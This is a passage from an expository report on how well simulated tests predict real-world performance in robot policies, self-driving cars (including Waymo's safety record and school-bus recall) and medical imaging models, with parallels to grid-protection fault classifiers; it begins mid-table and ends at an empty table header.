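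| Source | What was compared | Real trials | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues | 9 policies, route score after tuning | 405 | 0.875 | about 0.04 |
| Li and colleagues | 6 policies | 189 planned per policy | 0.924 | 0.056 |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 1 policy under 4 kinds of change | part of 1,600+ | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| *PlayWorld* | Varied policies | 20 per policy | 0.877 | not given |
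| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies | 540 | 0.983 | 0.002 |

The correlations are high, but the policies often differ so much that even a rough simulator could rank them. Li and colleagues, for example, included a barely trained policy that almost never succeeded. Choosing between two good policies is harder. The real-world scores are also uncertain. In 20 trials, a policy with a true success rate of 50% will usually score between 30% and 70%.

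### How world models go wrong

Some simulators underestimate how often a robot will succeed, and others overestimate it. The Veo model's predicted success rates were too low, while those of both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) were too high. That paper compares three policies on three tasks, with five real trials of each combination. A developer therefore cannot apply a standard correction and has to measure each simulator's error with real trials.

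Some of the optimism comes from invented successes, in which the generated video shows an object moving as intended although the robot never gripped it. *DreamTrue* (2026) found this in its baseline models, most clearly for policies that usually fail. Its improved model cut the average error in predicted success from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. That error was measured against a physics simulator, so the result does not establish accuracy on a real robot. In grid protection, counting failures as successes would be the worst kind of evaluation error because it would hide missed trips.

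*PrimeSim* (2026) shows that a high correlation can hide large errors. Its comparison model reached a correlation of 0.91 across eight policies but underestimated the three best by 12 to 18 points. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points, though here too the reference was another simulator.

Even a setting that only saves computing time can change how policies rank. A world model generates video by removing noise in several steps, and fewer steps make it faster. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that with only two steps, some of the tested models ranked a policy called Octo above another called OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots. Other models kept the correct order with two steps.

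*GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that an evaluator should preserve the risk profile of the policies as well as their ranking and success rates. Two policies can have the same success rate but differ in risk if one fails by stopping short of a cup and the other by knocking it onto someone.

### What a real trial costs

Researchers could find these errors because they could run the same policy on a real robot many times, under conditions they chose, usually without harming anyone. Such trials are easier to arrange than a fault on a transmission line, but they still take work. *X2Real* (2026) lists what each one may require: an available robot, someone to arrange and reset the scene, safety supervision and a judgement of whether the robot succeeded. Kadian and colleagues' runs took about six minutes each. OpenAI's robot hand also broke often, and repairs could change its behaviour, so the team could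 not treat all its results as coming from an identical machine.

Even in robotics, real-world evidence is scarcest where failure is dangerous. In Li and colleagues' study, operators stopped testing one policy on the drawer tasks after two trials because it might have damaged the robot, and the team recorded its success rate as zero. The Veo team used its world model to search for unsafe behaviour around hazards such as sharp objects, where real trials could injure people, and then reproduced some of that behaviour on real robots.

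A protection engineer cannot schedule trials and has to wait for faults to occur. At the fault rate that China's State Grid recorded in 2020, a single 50 km line would take about 280 years to have 45 faults, the number of real trials that Kadian and colleagues ran for each policy.

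## Self-driving cars tested in simulation and on the road

Developers of self-driving cars gather real-world evidence faster than protection engineers can, because their cars drive in traffic every day. But serious crashes are rare on the road too, and nobody can stage them with real pedestrians, so developers simulate them. Researchers have checked such simulations by running the same driving system in a small physical car and in a virtual copy of that car. The results often differed, and sometimes the system did worse in the simulator than in the physical car.

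### What developers simulate

In most self-driving cars, perception software turns camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) into a list of nearby objects. Planning software then chooses a path, and control software converts it into steering, braking and acceleration. An end-to-end system replaces some or all of these steps with a neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands.

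Developers often start a simulation from a recorded drive and change something in it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, tests whether its car could safely have kept going where it yielded (Waymo, *The Waymo World Model*, 2026). Its engineers can also move other road users, switch traffic lights, or change the weather and time of day.

They can also generate scenes that the fleet has never recorded. Waymo's world model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. It produces camera and lidar data for events such as a tornado, a flooded street, a truck facing the wrong way or an elephant on the road. The videos contain no readings from Waymo's lidar, so the model has to predict what the sensor would measure. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how closely the generated data match real sensor data, or on how often the car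 behaves the same way in generated and real scenes. These figures would matter because the world models used in robotics sometimes generated false successes.

Third, simulation lets a developer rerun thousands of old scenes after changing the software, to see whether the new version still handles them. Waymo reports billions of virtual miles, compared with nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads by February 2026.

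### Replay and closed-loop simulation

In a replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the self-driving car does. This can produce false alarms. If the new software brakes where the recorded car kept going, the car behind runs into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. A replay can also hide a danger, because a driver who gave way in the recording gives way again, even if the self-driving car now arrives too fast for a real driver to react.

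The simplest replay tests feed recorded images to the self-driving software and compare each command with what a human driver did. Because the commands don't move the car, these tests miss errors that build up. On the road, a slightly wrong steering angle would move the car and change the next image. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) found no statistically significant difference between the steering angles of simulated and physical cars, but the cars' positions on the track did differ. Comparing only the steering would have made the simulator look more faithful than it was.

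In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions affect what its sensors receive next, and other road users can react to it. This avoids the false collisions of replay, but the result depends on how well the simulator models human behaviour. If simulated drivers always notice the car and brake in time, reckless driving looks safe. The simulated images can also be wrong. Waymo points out that methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings produce broken images when the car strays far from its original route, because they have no data for places the cameras never saw. A generative model fills these gaps with plausible images that may not match the real scene.

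Replay is a fairer test for a protective relay than for a self-driving car. The relay's decision does not affect the fault's waveform until a breaker opens, so a field record can properly test the first decision to trip, but not what the relay would do after a trip that never happened in the recording.

### The same tests on virtual and physical cars

Stocco and colleagues tested three lane-following neural networks on a 1:16 scale car with a camera, and in a simulation of the car and its 11-metre indoor track. Each network could drive 50 laps without leaving the track, so the team made the task harder by corrupting the camera images with noise, blur, fog and other effects, at five levels of strength. In other runs, they added adversarial patterns, which are small changes to the image calculated to make the network steer the wrong way.

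The researchers ran one lap under each condition in each world, 642 laps in all, and scored every lap from 0 to 15. A lap without failure scored 0, and the score was highest if the car left the track early and could not return.

| Change to the images | Pairs of laps | Same score | Worse in simulation | Worse on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur, weather and similar | 285 | 165 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
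| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

Simulation therefore understated the risk from ordinary image problems and overstated the risk from deliberate attacks. In 25 of the 86 conditions that the cars completed without failure in simulation, the physical car left the track at least briefly.

The team also tested whether a network's uncertainty could help choose which conditions to repeat on the physical car. They measured uncertainty by running each network several times with random parts switched off and seeing how much the steering varied. Testing only the conditions with above-median uncertainty would have skipped 44 of the 86 physical tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures. But in four of the 44 skipped tests, or one in eleven, the car left the track for good. That miss rate may be acceptable for choosing what to test first, but it is too high to justify skipping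 physical tests.

Two features of the design make the 58% hard to interpret. The team trained separate networks for simulation and for the physical car, each on laps from its own environment, so every pair of laps compares two networks as well as two environments. The team also ran only one lap per condition in each environment, so the results don't show how often two physical laps under the same condition would have given different results.

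Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the same driving systems in every environment and repeated each test three to eight times. One system was an end-to-end network trained on real camera images. The other had separate modules and found obstacles by lidar. The team ran them on a small car in four set-ups:

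- a full simulation;
- vehicle-in-the-loop, in which the physical car moves but its software receives simulated sensor data;
- mixed reality, in which the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects added;
- the real track with real obstacles.

A failure was a collision or a departure from the lane.

| System and test | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
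| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

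The cars failed in seven of 29 real-world runs, and the simulation reproduced none of these failures. It produced five other failures, all in a test with no real-world failures. The simulated and real-world results matched only in the three tests with no failures in either.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the team gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles instead of the lidar's estimates. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the failures came from perception. They had not appeared in simulation because the simulator supplied ideal sensor data. The simulator also modelled the car's motion poorly. At the same throttle, the virtual car travelled 30% too far, and its left turns were 45% too tight. Yet when both cars had exact obstacle positions, their paths differed by only 0.25 m. The software continuously corrects the car's course, which probably cancelled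 much of the motion error, but it could not correct for an obstacle it perceived wrongly.

Engineers at several companies said in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. The ideal sensors in PROTECT-90 could likewise hide measurement problems.

Mixed reality matched the real results best. It removes the danger of hitting an obstacle, but it still needs a physical car and a real room, so it doesn't save the work of a physical trial. The samples are also small, since four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%.

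*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face forwards, using a larger vehicle. The researchers used simulation to find conditions in which the manoeuvre should be safe, then ran the real trials there, at a reverse speed of about 6 m/s. The real vehicle performed the same rotation as the simulated one, but comparing the two sets of results exposed a defect that neither revealed alone. Using simulation to choose the trial conditions is a sensible way to limit danger, but the real trials cannot show whether the simulator is right about the conditions it labels dangerous, or about higher speeds.

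### How often researchers compare the verdicts

Few studies measure how often a simulated pass or fail matches a real one, which is what a developer most needs to know. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that tried to measure or reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, and 96 compared driving behaviour such as speed or path. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates (how often the system hands over control).

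More realistic images do not necessarily make a simulated test's verdict more reliable. The review points out that they may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car has barely enough room to brake. The review calls for benchmarks that pair each simulated run with a physical one and count the two kinds of disagreement separately. A pass in simulation followed by a real failure creates false confidence, and a simulated failure that does not happen in reality is a false alarm. A single agreement rate, such as the 58% for corrupted images, does not distinguish between these errors, which have very different consequences.

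Some developers compare simulators with each other because it is cheaper than using a real car. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. *SimFusion* (2026) rechecks failures from a simple simulator in a more detailed one. Both methods can remove false alarms, but neither can reveal a failure that no simulator reproduces. Requiring agreement could also discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

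### Why road miles alone cannot settle safety

Developers might avoid these problems by driving real cars until the crash record is convincing. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving that would take.

Suppose that a car causes r deaths per mile on average. If deaths occur independently, the probability of driving n miles without one is

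P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

Driving n miles without a death shows with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver if a car with the human death rate, r per mile, would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. The smallest such n is ln(20) / r, or about 3 / r. In 2013, the US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the car must drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to reach that total. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

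Measuring the death rate accurately takes far longer. The uncertainty of a count is roughly its square root, so an estimate within 20% at 95% confidence requires about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock conclude that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The calculation assumes that the car stays the same throughout, so a developer who changes the software every few weeks has to argue that miles driven with earlier versions still count.

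In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) objected that all crashes might be a better measure than deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. This makes the evidence practical to collect, but it assumes that a car with few minor crashes will also have few fatal ones. That may not be true if the car drives well in ordinary traffic but makes rare, serious mistakes.

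Another contributor, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argued that RAND's question was unrealistic because it ignored everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers gain confidence from design and testing before the car reaches the road, and safe miles add to it. But the contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. If much of the initial confidence comes from simulation, doubts about the simulator also apply to the final confidence.

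*Sim2Val* (2025) uses simulation to make a limited number of real drives more informative. It pairs each real event with a simulated version of the same event, then applies a standard statistical correction:

estimate = real average + β × (average of all simulated events − average of the paired simulated events)

The factor β depends on how closely the simulated and real values vary together. In an invented example with β = 1, the nearest distance to another car averages 4.6 m in the real events and 5.0 m in their simulated versions. If the average over a much larger set of simulated events is 4.8 m, the paired events were slightly easier than average, so the estimate becomes 4.6 + (4.8 − 5.0) = 4.4 m. The simulator's constant error of 0.4 m cancels out in the subtraction.

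At intersections, 138 real events paired with their simulations, plus further simulation, gave the same precision as 807 real events alone. The simulator reconstructed logged drives, and its correlation with reality was unusually high, at 0.995. It also helped that the measure was the distance to another car, which has a value in every event. If the measure were crashes, a sample of 138 real events might include none, and β could not be estimated.

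Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that UN guidelines and the protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, call for physical tests to support simulated evidence.

### Waymo's road record

Waymo (2023) used both kinds of evidence in its account of its first million miles without a human driver, citing road data, reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of collision avoidance. In a reconstruction, engineers rebuild a real crash in a simulator and let the software drive one of the vehicles. If the other vehicle keeps to its reconstructed path, the test has the same weaknesses as replay. Reconstructions also cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

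Waymo's safety data now cover more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, regardless of who was at fault. It estimates 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

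Waymo calculates these figures itself, but it also sends its crash reports to the federal regulator. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised two limitations: the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare.

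The second limitation is that deaths are too rare to measure a reduction reliably. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but at the 2013 US rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. The miles also come from many versions of the software. The record is therefore strong evidence about injury crashes on the roads where Waymo operates, but much weaker evidence about deaths alone or about the next release.

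Waymo could collect this record only after deciding, on other evidence, that its cars could drive without a human. On its safety hub, the company calls the data "retrospective validation" and describes the assessment of readiness for release as a separate process.

### The school-bus recall

In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September, a car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for a bus, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after a media report. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 further cases. Bus cameras recorded them, according to Good Morning America. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes a letter in which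 the district wrote that, in one case, a student was still in the road when the car passed.

Waymo installed corrected software across its fleet between 5 and 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the updates, but the district counted five violations after that date, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the new software, but CBT News reports another violation on 1 December, after the whole fleet had been updated.

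Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but said it considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining the Austin cases. One of them occurred on 12 January 2026, almost two months after the whole fleet had received the fix.

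Waymo told NPR that a software issue had contributed to the problem, but it does not appear to have explained publicly why its earlier tests missed it. The recall covers software versions from the 20 August release up to the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. If the August release introduced the fault, rerunning old scenes could have caught it, provided that they included similar bus stops and counted passing a bus as a failure. The scenes may have been missing, the simulated buses or children may have behaved too simply, or the test may have had the wrong pass criterion. Each of these would need a different remedy, but an outsider cannot tell whether the simulator itself was at fault.

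No collisions occurred, so the crash record could not have revealed the problem. A fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still break a rule that protects children from a rare, severe accident. The number of violations doesn't give an error rate unless we also know how many stopped buses the cars met. Grid protection has an advantage because utilities report every misoperation, including those that cause no outage.

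### Staged release

Neither simulation nor mileage is enough before release, so developers expose the public to a new system gradually. They start in simulation, move to private tracks and then drive on public roads with a human ready to take over. They remove the human later, at first only in a limited area. Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek. It also releases software in stages, as it did with the school-bus fix.

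A human supervisor can often prevent a crash when the software makes a mistake, so supervised driving reveals failures at less risk. A relay acts too fast for anyone to intervene, so the nearest equivalent is to log a classifier's decisions on live signals while a conventional relay controls the breaker.

At each stage, developers and regulators learn from incident reports what the tests missed. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes. After the Austin complaints, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up times and whether it had an appropriate fix. Developers can then turn field events into new simulated tests. One of Waymo's published examples begins with a real encounter with a car driving the wrong way and continues with generated camera and lidar data.

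Staged release catches frequent faults early, but rare ones may appear only after the fleet has grown. A fault that occurs once in 10 million miles has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first million miles, but would occur about 27 times over 270 million. Adding each discovered fault to the simulator helps prevent its return. However, the simulator's tests then consist increasingly of problems the developer already knows about, so a high score on them is little evidence of how the car will handle an unfamiliar problem.

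## Medical imaging models built on simulated or synthetic images

Hospitals keep images of past patients, so medical imaging researchers can often compare artificial data with real data without exposing anyone to a new system. The field calls three very different kinds of artificial data "synthetic", and a good result with one is weak evidence about the others.

In physics-based simulation, a program calculates how X-rays would pass through a body of known anatomy, much as an EMT program calculates the waveforms of a fault. A generative model learns what real images tend to look like, without any such equations, and then produces new ones, often from a written description. Researchers also calculate backwards from finished images of real patients to the raw measurements that a scanner might have recorded. The clearest warning has come from this last practice, although it looks the safest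 because the patients are real.

### How processed images make an MRI test too easy

An MRI scanner measures how strongly coarse and fine patterns are present in an image and stores these values in a grid called k-space. Values near the centre describe broad shapes, and values near the edge describe fine detail. A Fourier transform, the standard way to split a signal into frequencies, turns an image into k-space, and its inverse turns k-space back into an image. Measuring all of k-space is slow, so researchers develop algorithms that reconstruct the image from a fraction of it.

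A fair test of such an algorithm needs raw k-space data, which few public databases contain. Many more offer finished images, and some researchers recreate k-space from those. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, traced how this inflates the results:

1. The scanner surrounds the measured k-space with zeros, which enlarges the image without adding information. It then converts the result into an image and keeps only the brightness of each pixel.
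2. A researcher downloads the image and applies a Fourier transform. The true measurements now sit in the centre of the new k-space, and the outer region, which held zeros, contains artificial values.
3. To imitate a fast scan, the researcher deletes most of the points but keeps more of them near the centre, as real fast scans do.
4. The algorithm reconstructs the image, and the researcher compares it with the downloaded one.

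In one example, the researcher keeps 17% of all points, which corresponds to a scan about six times faster. But many scanners double the size of k-space by default, which leaves the true measurements in the central quarter. If the points kept are strongly weighted towards the centre, the algorithm receives 38% of the true measurements, so the scan would be only 2.6 times faster. The comparison in the last step cannot detect this because the downloaded image went through the same processing.

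Shimron and colleagues measured the bias by processing raw data in controlled ways. They tested a neural network and two older methods: compressed sensing, which looks for an image that relatively few numbers can describe, and dictionary learning, which builds the image from small learned patches. The default padding lowered the average error by 26% to 42%, although the algorithms were no better. The test images came from only seven people, but the effect appeared for every algorithm and both sampling patterns. When the team applied a network trained on padded data to unpadded data, its performance fell by 47%, and fine details of the knee became hard to see.

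JPEG compression, which many databases use to save space, has a similar effect because it discards detail, leaving the algorithm less to reconstruct. The table shows the average error for a scan twice as fast as normal.

| Method | Error, uncompressed images | Error, heavily compressed images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | −44% |
| Compressed sensing | 0.0091 | 0.0030 | −67% |
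| Dictionary learning | 0.0114 | 0.0073 | −36% |

The measured error fell while the images became visibly worse. Compression also reversed the order of the two best methods. Some researchers defend using processed data because they only want to compare methods with each other, and Shimron and colleagues accept that this is sometimes useful. But the reversal shows that such a comparison can also rank the wrong method first. The network did stay ahead at higher speed-ups, and padding alone did not reverse any ranking.

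These experiments date from 2022, but the problem persists. Some datasets contain k-space values that an algorithm filled in because the scan had skipped them, which creates a similar bias. Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that depends on which points the scan measured.

The name "data crime" alludes to an older and more obvious mistake, the inverse crime, in which a researcher uses the same numerical model to simulate measurements and to reconstruct an image from them. A fault classifier tested on its own simulator's output has much the same problem. The simulator leaves out difficulties such as sensor distortion, much as padding and compression remove difficulties from MRI data before a test. Because the reference labels come from the same simulation, these omissions do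 not lower the classifier's score.

The parallel is imperfect because the MRI reference image is itself degraded, whereas a simulated fault's label is correct by construction and only its waveforms may be inaccurate. Shimron and colleagues could also measure the bias because they had raw data for comparison, which a designer without field records lacks.

### Simulated X-rays with matched anatomy

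Physics-based simulation has a better record, at least for training. Surgeons use X-rays during operations to see where their instruments are relative to bone, and a network that finds landmarks on the bones can help guide them. Early results were mixed. In *DeepDRR* (2018), a network trained on conventional simulated X-rays failed on real ones, but the same network worked when trained on a more detailed simulation. *Pose-dependent weights and Domain Randomization for fully automatic X-ray to CT Registration* (2020) cites evidence that networks trained only on simulated images perform four times worse on real ones.

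Gao, Killeen and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic data accelerates the development of generalizable learning-based algorithms*, ran an unusually well-controlled comparison of training on real and simulated X-rays, using a method they call SyntheX. They had 366 real hip X-rays from six cadavers and a CT scan (a 3D X-ray image) of each body. They worked out the camera position for every X-ray and simulated an image of the same body from that position, so the real and simulated sets had the same anatomy, viewpoints and labels, and differed only in appearance. They trained networks on images of five cadavers, tested them on real X-rays of the sixth, and repeated this for each cadaver.

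| Training images | Average landmark error, regular domain randomization | Strong domain randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 6.90 mm | 6.46 mm |
| Detailed simulation | 7.59 mm | 6.44 mm |
| Intermediate simulation | 6.83 mm | 7.18 mm |
| Crude simulation | 8.23 mm | 10.50 mm |
| Detailed simulation, larger set | 5.71 mm | 5.95 mm |

With strong randomization, models trained on detailed simulations did as well as those trained on real X-rays. Training on the larger set, with up to 10,000 images simulated from other people's CT scans, gave slightly better results than the real X-rays, though for landmarks the difference could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues write that detailed simulation consistently beat the cruder kinds, but with regular randomization the intermediate simulator had a lower landmark error than the detailed one. Strong randomization did not compensate for the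 crude simulator's poor physics and made its results worse, probably because the bones in its images already had too little contrast.

These averages include only landmarks that the network located with high confidence, so a network could lower its error by marking fewer landmarks as high-confidence. The 366 images also come from six bodies, which makes them weaker evidence than images of 366 different patients would be. A separate test on 60 X-rays of a seventh cadaver, taken with another manufacturer's scanner, gave an error of 6.16 mm, which is good evidence that the method does not depend on one machine.

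The result was worse for marking COVID-19 damage in the lungs. On 2,951 real chest X-rays, the simulation-trained network reached 85.03% accuracy, compared with 93.95% for training on real images. The simulated and real images came from different patients, and different experts had marked the damage, so the simulated physics may not have caused the gap. Marking the edge of a lung lesion also takes more judgement than locating a hip joint.

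The SyntheX results support training on simulated images when the physics is well understood and the anatomy comes from real scans. The team tested every network on real X-rays, so the results don't show that simulated images are adequate for testing. To run the equivalent experiment on fault classifiers, researchers would simulate each recorded fault on a model of the line where it happened, train one classifier on the recordings and another on the simulations, and test both on other recordings.

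*2D Versus 3D Diffusion for In Silico Training* (Rapuri, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same university, used the 366 X-rays to compare physics-based simulation with generative models. It generated images with a diffusion model, which starts from a random pattern and removes noise in many steps. Training on these images gave an error of 4.40 mm on the most confident predictions, compared with 4.89 mm for real X-rays and 7.83 mm for physics-based simulation. But when the team also counted much less confident predictions, the generated images gave the largest error, at 25.40 mm, compared with 18.94 mm for real X-rays and 17.92 mm for simulation.

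Rapuri and colleagues regard the high-confidence result as preliminary evidence that generated X-rays can replace real ones. The evidence is weak because they had trained the generator on real X-rays. For each cadaver's images, they used a generator trained on the other five cadavers, which appears to include the one they later used to test the landmark network.

### A simulated trial of two breast-imaging methods

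Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) simulated an entire clinical trial, called VICTRE, to compare two breast imaging methods. Digital mammography takes a flat X-ray of the breast, while tomosynthesis combines X-rays from many angles into slices. In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) asked whether the simulated trial would give the same result as a trial that a manufacturer had already run on patients.

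The simulated trial used 2,986 virtual patients with randomly varied breast anatomy, 1,944 of whom had inserted lesions. The lesions were either masses or microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. A program traced X-rays through each breast to produce the images, and 30 statistical detectors, called computational readers, judged whether a lesion was present. In the human trial, 31 radiologists read images of 326 women. Both trials scored the readers by AUC-ROC.

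| | Simulated trial | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC, mammography | 0.901 | 0.818 |
| AUC-ROC, tomosynthesis | 0.960 | 0.861 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis (standard error) | +0.059 (0.006) | +0.043 (0.017) |
| Gain for masses | +0.090 (0.008) | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Gain for microcalcifications | +0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

The simulation correctly predicted that tomosynthesis would do better overall than mammography, and by roughly the right amount. The team had adjusted the lesions until mammography performed about as well as in published studies, but this was a real prediction because the team did not analyse the tomosynthesis results while developing the models.

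The check was not very demanding, however. Given the uncertainty in the human trial, the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.08, so a fairly inaccurate simulator could also have agreed with the trial. There were also only two methods to rank, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the better one.

The two trials' estimates for microcalcifications go in opposite directions. Badano and colleagues call the results consistent because both trials found a smaller gain for microcalcifications than for masses. But the estimates differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which is more than chance usually produces. One possible cause is that virtual patients keep perfectly still, so tiny deposits look sharper than in real images. The trials also defined these lesions differently.

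The simulated readers had an easier task as well. They were given the lesion's shape and where it would be if there was one, as *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains, while a radiologist has to search the whole breast. This may be part of the reason the simulated AUC-ROC was 0.08 to 0.10 higher than the human one for both methods, an error larger than the gain the trial set out to measure. Much of that error cancelled out when the trial compared the two methods. Simulated robot tests can likewise rank policies correctly but get their success rates wrong.

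VICTRE supports using simulation to compare two devices with well-understood physics when a human trial has already answered a similar question. Badano and colleagues conclude that regulators would probably have made a similar decision from the simulated data. They also warn that the findings do not directly apply to other devices, and see simulation as a way to reduce human trials rather than replace them. VICTRE took 1.75 years, compared with about four for the human trial, and used an estimated third of the resources. Even so, a human trial comparing the two technologies in more than 100,000 patients was still under way in 2024, according to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*.

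### Generated chest X-rays and outside hospitals

Recent work has moved towards generative models. The main test of a classifier trained on their images is external validation, which uses patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Classifiers often do worse at new hospitals even when no simulation is involved. *Synthetically enhanced* cites a study of four commercial chest X-ray tools in which sensitivity (recall for people with the disease) ranged from 63% to 90% for collapsed lungs and from 62% to 95% for fluid around the lungs.

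In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) tested whether generated images can reduce this loss. They trained a diffusion model, RoentGen-v2, on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports from one hospital in Boston, then used it to produce 565,154 images with chosen findings, sex, age and race. They trained disease classifiers in several ways and tested them on more than 137,000 real X-rays from five institutions. The table gives the average AUC-ROC across diseases.

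| Test images | Real training images only | Real and generated images mixed | Generated images first, then real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Training on generated images and then fine-tuning on real ones gave the best result on every test set, though on CheXpert it nearly tied with mixing the two. With this approach, fewer than 10,000 real images matched the performance of a classifier trained on all 66,000. Training on generated images alone scored 0.756 in Boston, slightly worse than training on real images, and 0.753 on PadChest, where it did better than real images. Even the best classifier scored lower at every outside institution than in Boston. Testing on more Boston patients, or on images generated from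 Boston data, would not have revealed this drop. The DECODE project's line-fault classifier also did worse on another country's grid, and its drop was much larger.

Moroianu and colleagues also compared the underdiagnosis rate across patient groups. This rate is the share of people with a disease whom the classifier labels as having no finding. Training first on generated images reduced the gap between the best and worst groups by 19.3% on average, but the gap remained large. Among groups defined by sex and age in Boston, it fell from 61 to 52 percentage points. The gap in AUC-ROC between such groups grew on PadChest, from 0.295 to 0.315, though this change is within the margin of error.

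Generators also tend to perform worst for the patient groups for which developers most need synthetic images. RoentGen-v2's training data included 2,452 real X-rays of Asian patients and 45,102 of White patients. After repeated attempts, an automatic check still rejected 9.4% of the requested images, nearly always because the image did not match the requested race. This left about 98,000 synthetic images for the Asian group and about 156,000 for each of the others.

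Higher sensitivity can also bring more false alarms. *Impact of synthetic data on training a deep learning model*, a 2025 study of contrast-enhanced mammography, added simulated lesions to images of healthy breasts. The study reports that this helped a network find more lesions when real examples were few, but the network's precision fell.

### Generated images as a test set

Generated images could also help evaluate a finished model on kinds of patients who are rare in the real test data. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, tried this with a chest X-ray classifier trained on real images. They replaced its real test set with images generated for the same mix of patients and compared the results, using their own generator, CompDiff, and two others.

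| Generator | Error in the classifier's AUC-ROC | Error in its underdiagnosis rate | Radiologists' realism score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
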